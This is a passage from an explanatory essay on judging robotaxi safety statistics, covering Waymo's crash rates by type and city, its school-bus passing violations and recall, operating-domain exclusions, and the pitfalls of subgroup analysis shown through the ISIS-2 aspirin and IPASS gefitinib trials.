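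That row probably understates Waymo's advantage. San Francisco's human rate seems low because of the missing property-damage crashes, and on injury crashes the city looks much like the others. The baseline also covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco, where crashes are more frequent. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 73% below the 2022 county rate of 5.86, compared with 35% below the baseline. This is only a rough check, because the years and methods differ. Official figures also show human miles in the San Francisco area rising by 29% between 2023 and 2024 while crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting, but found that it did not alter their overall conclusion.

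The mix of surface streets could also matter. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Standardizing for this would require the miles driven at each speed limit, which nobody has.

### Waymo's results by crash type

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo staff divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmark was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The rate of single-vehicle injury crashes was also lower than the human benchmark by a statistically significant amount.

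Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, which gives a better view of the rarer types. It now reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The table shows the main types, with the number of crashes expected of human drivers followed by Waymo's actual number:

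| Crash type | Injury crashes: human, Waymo | Difference | Airbag crashes: human, Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404, 15 | 96% lower | 241, 12 | 95% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169, 88 | 48% lower | 57, 34 | 41% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93, 7 | 93% lower | Not listed | |
| Single vehicle | 72, 2 | 97% lower | 54, 0 | 100% lower |
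| Vehicles side by side | 68, 12 | 82% lower | 23, 3 | 87% lower |
| Cyclist | 65, 9 | 86% lower | Not listed | |
| Secondary (hit after an earlier collision) | 55, 23 | 59% lower | 30, 19 | Not significant |
| Motorcycle | 43, 8 | 82% lower | Not listed | |
| Head-on | Not listed | | 13, 9 | Not significant |

All the percentages are statistically significant. Waymo had fewer head-on and secondary airbag crashes than expected, but too few crashes of either type have happened to rule out chance. Deaths are rarer still, and Scanlon and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a system with a tenth of the national rate of fatal crashes would need about 340 million miles to demonstrate a difference, while one with half the rate would need 1.45 billion. These counts exclude dangerous driving that causes no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

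Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it prevented. Freeways have no crossing traffic, and 45% to 53% of their police-reported crashes are rear-end crashes, the type in which Waymo's advantage is smallest. If its advantage in each crash type were the same on freeways, its overall advantage would be smaller there. Rear-end crashes at freeway speeds have different causes from those at traffic lights, so the advantage may not be the same. Either way, the 82% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to freeways.

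Waymo's ranking of cities is also nearly the reverse of the IIHS ranking. Waymo reports injury crash rates 90% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, 71% lower in Phoenix and 65% lower in Los Angeles. The rankings differ mainly because San Francisco's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's data and 1.28 in the IIHS study. Waymo uses the county instead of the urban area, adjusts for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Each of these defensible choices raises the human rate in San Francisco.

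As a result, Waymo's pooled figure largely reflects San Francisco, which provides 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo weights the human rates by its own miles in each city, so differences in the mix of cities don't distort the comparison. But for a resident of Los Angeles, that city's own figure of 65% is still more useful than the pooled one.

The correction for unreported injuries is another reason for caution. Without it, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, and in Los Angeles about 49% instead of 65%. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That figure is an estimate of injury crashes prevented, and it would be about 510 without the correction. The true figure is probably closer to 841 than to 510, since many human injury crashes go unreported, but the correction is a national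 estimate and may not fit these cities. The airbag results are better evidence because they need no such correction and vary less, from 77% lower in Phoenix and Los Angeles to 92% lower in Atlanta.

Vehicle age, which weakened Tesla's comparison with the average US car, seems to matter little in Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

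### Why a crash type's share can rise while its rate falls

Most other companies don't publish how many miles their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. They can still compare the share of crashes of each type, but shares are easy to misread.

Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles, eight at intersections and two rear-end crashes. An automated system has two crashes over the same distance, one of each type. Rear-end crashes have gone from 20% of the total to 50%, so the system seems to have a problem with them. But it has half as many as human drivers do. The share rose only because intersection crashes fell even more. In general,

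change in share = change in the type's rate ÷ change in the overall rate

Here the rear-end crash rate is 0.5 times the human rate and the overall crash rate is 0.2 times the human rate, so rear-end crashes' share of all crashes is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times the human share. Waymo's real figures follow the same pattern. Waymo has 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than expected of human drivers, but these make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected of human drivers.

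*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the share of each crash type in driverless and human crashes, covering all companies that report driverless crashes to NHTSA. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort 2,450 incidents by type, and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes, using several definitions of a reportable crash. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large in driverless operation as in human driving. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

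Shares alone can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but combining them with the IIHS rate gives an estimate. In a group of incidents that almost all involved Waymo cars, Jang found that the share of turn-across-path crashes was 0.09 to 0.32 times the human share. Multiplying this by the IIHS figure for Waymo's overall crash rate, 0.32 times the human rate, suggests that Waymo's rate of such crashes is 90% to 97% lower than human drivers'. This is approximate because the human samples differ, but it agrees with the 96% reduction at intersections that Waymo reported.

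The turning result is less certain than the single-vehicle one. The language model chose the correct crash type in 74% of the cases that Jang could check, but Jang could not check its coding of turn-across-path crashes. Jang also ran the comparison with every left-turn or U-turn crash counted as turn-across-path. These crashes still made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes in the direct comparisons, but not after Jang adjusted the human crash data to reflect the conditions in which automated cars drive.

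Other apparent differences came from the definitions. When any tow counted as evidence of a serious crash, crashes involving a reversing vehicle made up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes as they did for human drivers. None of them counted as serious if the other party's vehicle had to be towed, because all had qualified through a tow of the automated car. The definition of "driverless" also varied by company. Waymo entered "none" for the operator, whereas Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. A search for "none" would return 455 Waymo incidents and only one from all other companies combined.

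Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones involved an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries. This is a good defense of the overall result, but empty cars still lower the injury figures.

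### The dawn, dusk and turning results

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) seems to conflict with these results. It compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles in California with 35,113 involving human-driven ones, matching accidents that happened in similar conditions. Automated vehicles did better in most scenarios, but their odds of an accident were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times when turning.

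The automated group included both driverless cars like Waymo's and cars with driver assistance systems, in which a person is still responsible for driving. Its combined results therefore don't show how safe either kind is. The reporting rules also differed, because companies had to report very minor contacts that human drivers would rarely mention to the police.

A more basic problem is that accident reports don't record how far the vehicles drove in each condition. Suppose human drivers have 95 crashes in daylight and 5 at dusk, and automated cars have 19 and 5 over the same distance, split between daylight and dusk in the same way. The odds ratio for dusk is (5 ÷ 19) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) = 5, although both crash equally often at dusk, because the automated cars have a fifth as many crashes in daylight. A ratio of 5 could also mean that automated cars drive more at dusk, or that they crash more often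 then.

The turning result may not contradict Jang's either, because "turning" covers many kinds of crash, while Jang separated turns across another vehicle's path from the rest. Driverless cars could have fewer crashes of the first kind and more of other turning crashes. Jang considers the two studies too different to compare directly and does not try to reconcile them.

The dawn and dusk result deserves a proper test, but some of the data it needs are missing. Waymo knows when its own cars drive, while the official figures for human miles are annual averages that are not broken down by time of day.

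## Operating domains and Waymo's failures around school buses

Waymo's crash rates apply only to the places and conditions in which its cars operate. Those limits make up the *operational design domain* (ODD). NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator's letter of questions to Waymo, defines an ODD as the conditions for which a developer designs a driving system. These can include weather, location, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic.

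### How developers describe an ODD

Two standards give developers a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. The British Standards Institution published PAS 1883 in 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023. Both sort conditions under the same three headings. *Scenery* covers what stays in place, such as road type, lanes, junctions and roadworks. *Environmental conditions* include weather, lighting, smoke and wireless connections. *Dynamic elements* are other road users and the car itself. A short ODD might read "city streets with limits up to 45 mph, day or night, light rain but no snow, in traffic that includes pedestrians and cyclists".

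The developer decides what to enter under each heading and how finely to divide it. For example, an ODD that lists only "buses" leaves open whether the car can handle a school bus that is unloading children. A moving school bus is ordinary traffic, but when it stops for children it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and drivers must then treat it much like a red light. NHTSA's letter counts these signs and signals as traffic control devices. Broader descriptions have the same gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes each city for insurers by its mix of roads, density of intersections, share of intersections with signals, weather and hours of operation, none of which would identify a street with a stopped school bus.

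At the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), a driver assistance system hands control back to the driver, but a Level 4 car has no driver and must bring itself to a safe stop. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that stopping can be dangerous, because a car that halts in its lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Developers therefore need to test what happens at the edge of the ODD as well as inside the ODD.

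### What an exclusion does to the crash rate

Suppose a fleet drives 900,000 miles in dry weather with 9 crashes and 100,000 miles in heavy rain with 6. Its overall crash rate is 15 per million miles. If the company stops operating in heavy rain, the rate falls to 10 solely because the mix of conditions has changed, since the cars drive as they did before.

Whether the exclusion makes anyone safer depends on how the passengers travel instead. If they ride with human drivers who crash 30 times per million miles in heavy rain, there are 3 crashes instead of 6, but if those drivers crash 80 times per million miles, there are 8. The company's reported rate falls by a third either way, so outsiders need crash rates for the excluded condition to tell which happened.

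Excluding a condition that the cars handle badly is still a legitimate safety measure, and Waymo used it twice in 2026. According to NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix for construction zones, and in another recall it tightened weather limits on all affected cars by April 20. A state can also impose an exclusion, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). A fair comparison of crash rates before and after any of these changes has to use only the conditions that both periods share.

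### The violations in Austin and Atlanta

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces its school bus problem to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first such event that Waymo knows of happened on September 22.

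NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report from Atlanta. A driverless Waymo had come out of a side street and driven around the front of a stopped bus, close to students getting off.

The Austin school district used cameras on its buses to count illegal passes by Waymo cars. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Waymo on November 20, lists 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, according to the district police chief, who is quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

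Five of the 19 passes came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the updates until November 17, so these five passes don't prove that the fix failed. But the violations continued after December 10, when Waymo filed its recall covering 3,067 vehicles. On January 12, 2026, one of its cars passed a bus picking up students in Austin, and the district reported another incident two days later, on a special-needs route. By then the district had counted 24 violations. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

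On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, and said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the fix helped. The fix was clearly incomplete, but it may have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before November 17, and the investigation stayed open for almost a year afterward, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if their weekly rate had fallen by two thirds.

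Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, since the later incidents could all have happened between November and March. Eight months without a citation is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because schools were closed for part of that time and many districts have no cameras on their buses. NHTSA has not yet announced why the later incidents happened or whether Waymo must do more.

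### Violations that leave no trace in crash data

Nobody has reported a collision in any of these incidents, so they do not appear in the crash data researchers use to calculate Waymo's safety record. By contrast, when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report within a week, according to NHTSA.

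A row for stopped school buses in Waymo's table of crash types would have shown zero crashes, so adding one would not have revealed the problem. An evaluator has to count a different outcome, such as illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. Publicly, Waymo's safety chief has said only that the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, in a statement that Education Week (2026) reprinted. In Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.3% if Waymo's cars met 500 stopped buses a week, and 3% if they met 50.

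The absence of collisions in 30 recorded passes is also weak evidence of safety, because the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as about 10%.

Between August 2025 and January 2026, Austin issued more than 7,000 tickets for illegally passing stopped school buses, nearly all of them to human drivers. Koopman compares violations per vehicle. Waymo had 24 violations among about 200 cars, or 12%, compared with roughly 1% for Austin's other cars. This overstates the difference, because a robotaxi drives about three times as far in a year as a typical private car. Waymo's rate per mile would be closer to four times that of other cars, and nobody knows how the rates compare per encounter with a stopped bus.

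Koopman also makes a more informative comparison: about 98% of the people who got a ticket did not get a second one that semester. Every Waymo runs the same software, so it is arguably more natural to treat the fleet as one driver with 24 violations than as about 200 drivers, most with none.

### Untested, leniently scored or tested and passed

Waymo's testing could have let this happen in three ways. Waymo may have left the situation out of its tests, it may have included the situation but scored it too leniently, or the cars may have passed a reasonable test and then failed on the road. The evidence is different for the August release and the November fix.

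We can't tell from the public evidence which of the first two explanations applies to the August release. Waymo had plainly thought about school buses, since its cars had features for handling them, but its recall filing doesn't describe the tests it ran beforehand. A missing test seems somewhat more likely to me than a lenient one, because the fault arose from an old feature interacting with new predictions. A test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would have missed it.

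The signs of leniency all come from later decisions. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, and the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. A company that judges itself against average drivers might accept some illegal passes in testing, but there is no direct evidence that Waymo did.

Waymo's long driving record could not have revealed the fault either. According to NHTSA, its cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, the month before the release. Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers, and the school bus failures are a good reason to do so.

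The third explanation fits the November fix best. Waymo says it installed the fix after "successful validation", but its cars kept passing buses. A successful test is informative only about the situations it covered, and the recorded incidents had several causes.

The January 12 incident involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes how the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. A software test that assumed the remote assistant would answer correctly would have recorded a success.

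In Atlanta, Waymo said that its car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign from where it was, according to O'Kane (2025), *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes another problem in some of the Austin videos, where cars drove past a bus's first stop arm and then halted abruptly beside the bus. Koopman points out that this does not match the recall filing, in which the cars stop properly and then set off too soon. The dates may not match either. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district counts violations from the first week of classes in August, and any that happened that early would be hard to blame on software that most of the cars did not receive until mid-September.

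Whether Waymo tested the scenario depends on how finely one defines it. The November software was tested on stopped school buses and passed, but if hidden signals, late stops and wrong answers from remote staff count as separate categories, the tests probably missed some of them. The failures most likely happened because the validation was too narrow. According to a company statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo was still working with the district after the fix to collect data on the buses' light patterns, which supports this explanation. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its tests, results and pass criteria, and publishing them would settle the question.

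### Lower total harm and a risk to children

The year before these incidents, Koopman and Widen imagined a similar case, in which automated cars halve the number of road deaths but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They argue that few people would accept this, so causing less total harm than human drivers is necessary but not sufficient. They also quote an example from Goodall of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall.

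Koopman and Widen give two main reasons. One is that a new technology should not move risk onto a vulnerable group, even if total risk falls. The other is negligence. Courts judge a driver by what happened in the case before them, so a perfect 40-year record is no defense for running a red light while drunk. They think companies should be held to the same standard for their software.

The first reason is hard to apply to Waymo, because nobody has shown that its cars put children near school buses in more danger than human drivers do. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that children may be safer around its cars in general. The negligence argument does not depend on this comparison, because passing a stopped school bus is illegal even if other drivers do it too, and the car could have waited.

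Koopman turns this into a test for robotaxis, which should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. The test is a version of the worst-category rule, so it also becomes harder to pass as the categories get finer. Koopman limits this problem by applying the test to clear-cut situations that a reasonable driver would handle easily, and a stopped school bus is clearly one of them.

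The opposing argument is that delaying deployment also causes deaths. Koopman and Widen attribute its best-known version to Kalra and Groves (2017), who argued for deploying automated vehicles once they are even 10% safer than human drivers instead of waiting for them to be nearly perfect. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving with 10% fewer deaths per mile, each year of delay would mean about 400 more deaths. Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure such a difference in deaths early on. That objection was strong when robotaxi companies had driven a few million miles each, but it is weaker now that Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles.

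Waymo's response to the school bus incidents also relied on totals. It told Fox 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and that their performance around school buses had materially improved. The crash figure covers pedestrians in every situation, so it doesn't measure how safely the cars drive around school buses.

However, the argument about delay concerned the choice between deploying automated cars and keeping them off the road. The Austin district asked for much less, and by a rough calculation, meeting its request would cause one extra injury crash every five to seven months. Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, or about 650 per car, so 200 cars in Austin would drive about 130,000. If they drove evenly through the week, about 32,000 of those miles would fall within the district's hours on school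 days. The estimate assumes that human drivers would take over those miles, and it uses national injury-crash rates for surface streets and Waymo's 82% advantage.

At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would pass about 40 buses illegally in that time. Judged by injuries alone, the shutdown would be worthwhile only if more than about one pass in 40 injured someone. The true rate is almost certainly lower, because at one in 40 the 7,000 ticketed passes in Austin would have caused about 175 injuries in a few months. Counting a child's injury as ten times worse than an average one would lower the threshold to one pass in 400, which still seems higher than the true rate.

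Waymo was probably right, in terms of total harm, to oppose a full shutdown during school hours, but it had a much weaker case for changing nothing. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have kept its cars away from scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, or put safety drivers in the cars that went near them. Austin's schools have had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Avoiding a few streets for a few minutes would have moved far fewer miles to human drivers than an eight-hour shutdown. Waymo accepted broader limits on freeways and in bad weather the following year.

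## Clinical trial subgroups that misled and one that did not

The school bus failures had a visible cause, and cameras recorded them. Evaluators often know little more than that one category looks worse than the rest, and the difference could be real or luck. Medical researchers have argued about this problem for decades, because a clinical trial estimates an average effect while doctors treat particular people. They call the categories of patients within a trial *subgroups*, and a real difference in treatment effect between subgroups an *interaction*.

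A doctor who believed the subgroup result in one large trial would have withheld a lifesaving drug, while a doctor who ignored the subgroup result in another would have given many patients the worse treatment. Both trials assigned treatments at random, which made a reversal like the one in the kidney stone figures very unlikely. The remaining question is whether the treatment works differently in different categories.

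### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

*Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 patients admitted to 417 hospitals with suspected heart attacks. Half took aspirin daily for a month and half took a placebo. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin (9.4%) had died of vascular causes such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo (11.8%). Aspirin cut the odds of these deaths by 23%, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 100,000 trials.

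The paper then divides the patients by astrological birth sign. The Oxford statistician Richard Peto, whose unit ran the trial, later published the numbers of deaths, as Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*:

| Birth sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo | Odds of death with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | 9% higher |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 | 28% lower |
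| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | 23% lower |

(The 9% is more than 150 against 147 would suggest, presumably because slightly fewer patients with these two signs received aspirin.)

According to Cates, in *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, editors at the *Lancet* wanted a table of results by subgroup, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared birth signs. Nobody involved thought that birth signs changed aspirin's effect, but the researchers wanted readers to see how misleading the other lines could be. They wrote that the overall result is the best estimate of aspirin's effect on people born under Gemini. Withholding aspirin from Gemini and Libra patients would have caused about 24 extra deaths for every 1,000 of them.

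Even if aspirin works equally well for everyone, a result like this was more likely than not. Each sign would then have about 67 deaths on aspirin and 85 on placebo, few enough for luck to matter. By a rough calculation, any one sign would have a 7% chance of showing higher odds of death on aspirin, and there would be a 56% chance that at least one of the twelve did. Only about four of the twelve would show a statistically significant benefit, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if aspirin did nothing.

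Aspirin also seemed not to work in people with diabetes or in people who had already had a heart attack. These differences were about as large, statistically, as the astrological one, but they were more dangerous because a doctor could easily invent a biological reason for either. The ISIS-2 researchers rejected both. A different trial had hinted at the opposite pattern for diabetes. In ISIS-2 itself, aspirin clearly reduced new heart attacks among patients who had already had one, from 66 among 1,483 patients to 38 among 1,454.

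Regulators made this mistake with aspirin. A 1978 trial of 585 people who had recently had a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain seemed to show that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women, but only 179 of the patients were women. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this purpose only in men and did not include women until 1998.

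### How many tests it takes to raise a false alarm

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test it separately in twelve subgroups at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them gives a false positive is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

So there is a 46% chance of at least one spurious finding. Researchers can reduce this to about 5% by using a stricter significance level for each test, 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.4%, but this makes real effects harder to detect.

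The number of subgroups understates the problem, because researchers can also vary the outcome. CTSU, Peto's trial unit, gives the example of ISIS-1, an earlier heart attack trial of the drug atenolol. The drug reduced deaths up to the day after treatment began by 30% overall and by 71% among people born under Leo, the only sign with a significant result. For deaths over the first week, Scorpio was the only sign with a significant benefit.

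Grouping categories after seeing the results gives researchers even more ways to find a misleading subgroup. Peto explains that the ISIS-2 researchers looked at all twelve astrological signs and combined the ones where aspirin seemed least promising. Twelve signs give 66 possible pairs. An evaluator does the same thing by merging the worst rows in a table of failure rates into a "problem area".

### Gefitinib and a mutation in the tumor

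Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*, describe the IPASS trial, which enrolled 1,217 people in East Asia with advanced lung adenocarcinoma. Nearly all had never smoked or had smoked lightly and quit. Half took gefitinib, a pill that blocks the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein that triggers cell growth. The other half had standard chemotherapy. The main outcome was how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse. AstraZeneca, which makes gefitinib, sponsored the trial and analyzed the data.

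| Patients | Number | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Tumor response, gefitinib | Tumor response, chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,217 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.85) | 43.0% | 32.2% |
| EGFR mutation | 261 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.64) | 71.2% | 47.3% |
| No EGFR mutation | 176 | 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98) | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| Mutation status unknown | 780 | 0.68 (0.58 to 0.81) | Not listed | Not listed |

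The *hazard* is the rate at which patients who are still stable get worse or die at a given moment. The *hazard ratio* is the hazard on gefitinib divided by the hazard on chemotherapy, so a ratio below 1 favors gefitinib. If 10 of 100 stable patients on chemotherapy get worse or die in a month, a ratio of 0.74 implies that about 7 of 100 on gefitinib do. For patients without the mutation, the ratio of 2.85 implies about 26 of 100 on gefitinib, given the same chemotherapy rate.

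A single hazard ratio is a good summary only if the ratio stays roughly constant over time, and in IPASS as a whole it didn't. As *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy* points out, patients on gefitinib were doing worse than those on chemotherapy at three months, the same at six and better at twelve. The median time until the cancer got worse was 5.7 months on gefitinib and 5.8 on chemotherapy, even though the hazard ratio was 0.74.

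Mok and colleagues attribute the crossing of the curves to the two kinds of tumor. Patients without the mutation got worse quickly on gefitinib. After four months, 21 of 91 were still in follow-up without progression, compared with 58 of 85 on chemotherapy. Patients with the mutation did well for much longer, so they dominated the later results. The curves did not cross within either kind of tumor, so the crossing in the pooled result was a sign that it combined two different groups.

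Whether gefitinib looks better than chemotherapy also depends on how many of the tumors have the mutation. About 60% of the tumors that the researchers could test had it, because they had recruited the sort of patients who tend to have it. In an earlier trial with unselected patients, the share was 12%. If the response rates in the table held at that share, gefitinib would shrink tumors in about 10% of patients and chemotherapy in about 26%. The two rates would be equal if 48% of tumors had the mutation. This is only a rough guide, since patients in the earlier trial differed in other ways too, but gefitinib could easily have done worse than chemotherapy in a different group of patients, even with the same effects on each kind of tumor.

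Even in the population that IPASS studied, giving everyone gefitinib would have been a mistake. Of 1,000 such patients, about 400 would lack the mutation, and about 90 of those would miss out on a tumor response they would have had with chemotherapy. Mok and colleagues recommended testing tumors before the first treatment whenever possible.

The trial did not prove that gefitinib shortened these patients' lives. In an early analysis with 94 deaths among them, the hazard ratio for death was 1.38 (confidence interval 0.92 to 2.09). Many patients switched drugs when their cancer got worse, which makes differences in survival harder to detect. *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* gives switching as the likely reason why survival among patients with the mutation ended up about the same on gefitinib (21.6 months) and chemotherapy (21.9 months).

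### Testing the difference between subgroups

A significant result in one subgroup and a non-significant result in another don't show that a treatment works only in the first. A result can miss significance because the effect is absent or because the subgroup is small, and testing each subgroup separately doesn't distinguish between these. CTSU illustrates this with an invented trial that divides patients by whether they were born on an odd or an even day of the month. Among those with odd birthdays, 22 of 500 die on the treatment and 38 of 500 without it, which is a significant difference. Among those with even birthdays, 18 of 500 die on the treatment and 22 of 500 without it, which isn't. But chance could easily produce the difference between these two effects.

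The right comparison is between the two effects. Let d₁ and d₂ be the estimated effects in two subgroups that share no patients, and let SE₁ and SE₂ be their standard errors, which measure how far chance typically moves each estimate. The *interaction test* divides the difference by its own standard error:

z = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the true effects are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of cases. For the birthday example, z is 0.87, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance 38% of the time (a p-value of 0.38).

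For hazard ratios, the calculation uses natural logarithms, so that halving and doubling the hazard count as equal and opposite effects. The standard error comes from the confidence interval, whose width on the log scale is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. For the two kinds of tumor in IPASS:

No mutation: d₁ = ln 2.85 = 1.047, SE₁ = (ln 3.98 − ln 2.05) ÷ 3.92 = 0.169

Mutation: d₂ = ln 0.48 = −0.734, SE₂ = (ln 0.64 − ln 0.36) ÷ 3.92 = 0.147

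z = (1.047 + 0.734) ÷ √(0.169² + 0.147²) = 1.781 ÷ 0.224 = 8.0

Chance would produce a z of 8 far less than once in a billion trials. Converting back from logarithms gives a hazard ratio 5.9 times as high without the mutation as with it (confidence interval about 3.8 to 9.2).

IPASS had one other significant interaction. Gefitinib seemed to work better in patients aged 65 and over (0.58) than in younger ones (0.81), with a p-value of 0.03 (z = 2.2). But age was one of five clinical characteristics the researchers planned to examine, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Both age groups did better on gefitinib, so the choice of drug wouldn't change even if the difference were real.

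The astrological split is more troubling, because it passes the test. The log odds ratios are 0.086 for Gemini and Libra and −0.329 for the other signs, with standard errors of about 0.12 and 0.055, estimated from the numbers of deaths. That gives a z of about 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.002. The calculation is correct, but the p-value is valid only if somebody chose Gemini and Libra before seeing the data. If aspirin worked equally well for all twelve signs and an analyst always picked the two worst, those two would differ from the other ten by an average z of about 2.1, so the typical result would be "significant" even though there was no real difference. Multiplying the p-value by 66, the number of possible pairs, raises it to about 0.13, which is not significant.

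The test also rules out only chance as an explanation. In the insurance institute's study of Waymo, the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco has a z of about 3.7 if the human rates are exact, but missing police reports probably explain much of the gap. Random assignment protects a trial from this error because the same record-keeping covers both treatments.

### Judging a subgroup claim with ICEMAN

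Since a small p-value is not enough, researchers have drawn up checklists. One of the best known is ICEMAN, the Instrument for assessing the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses ("effect modification" is another term for interaction). *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, the plan for a survey of cancer trials, uses the version for randomized trials, which has five core questions. They give very different answers for the three subgroup results:

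| ICEMAN question | Birth signs and aspirin | Age and gefitinib | EGFR mutation and gefitinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | No | No prediction reported | Earlier studies pointed this way, but the analysis was exploratory |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | No | None cited | Yes, from several studies |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | Only if one ignores how they chose the signs | Weakly (p = 0.03) | Yes (z = 8.0) |
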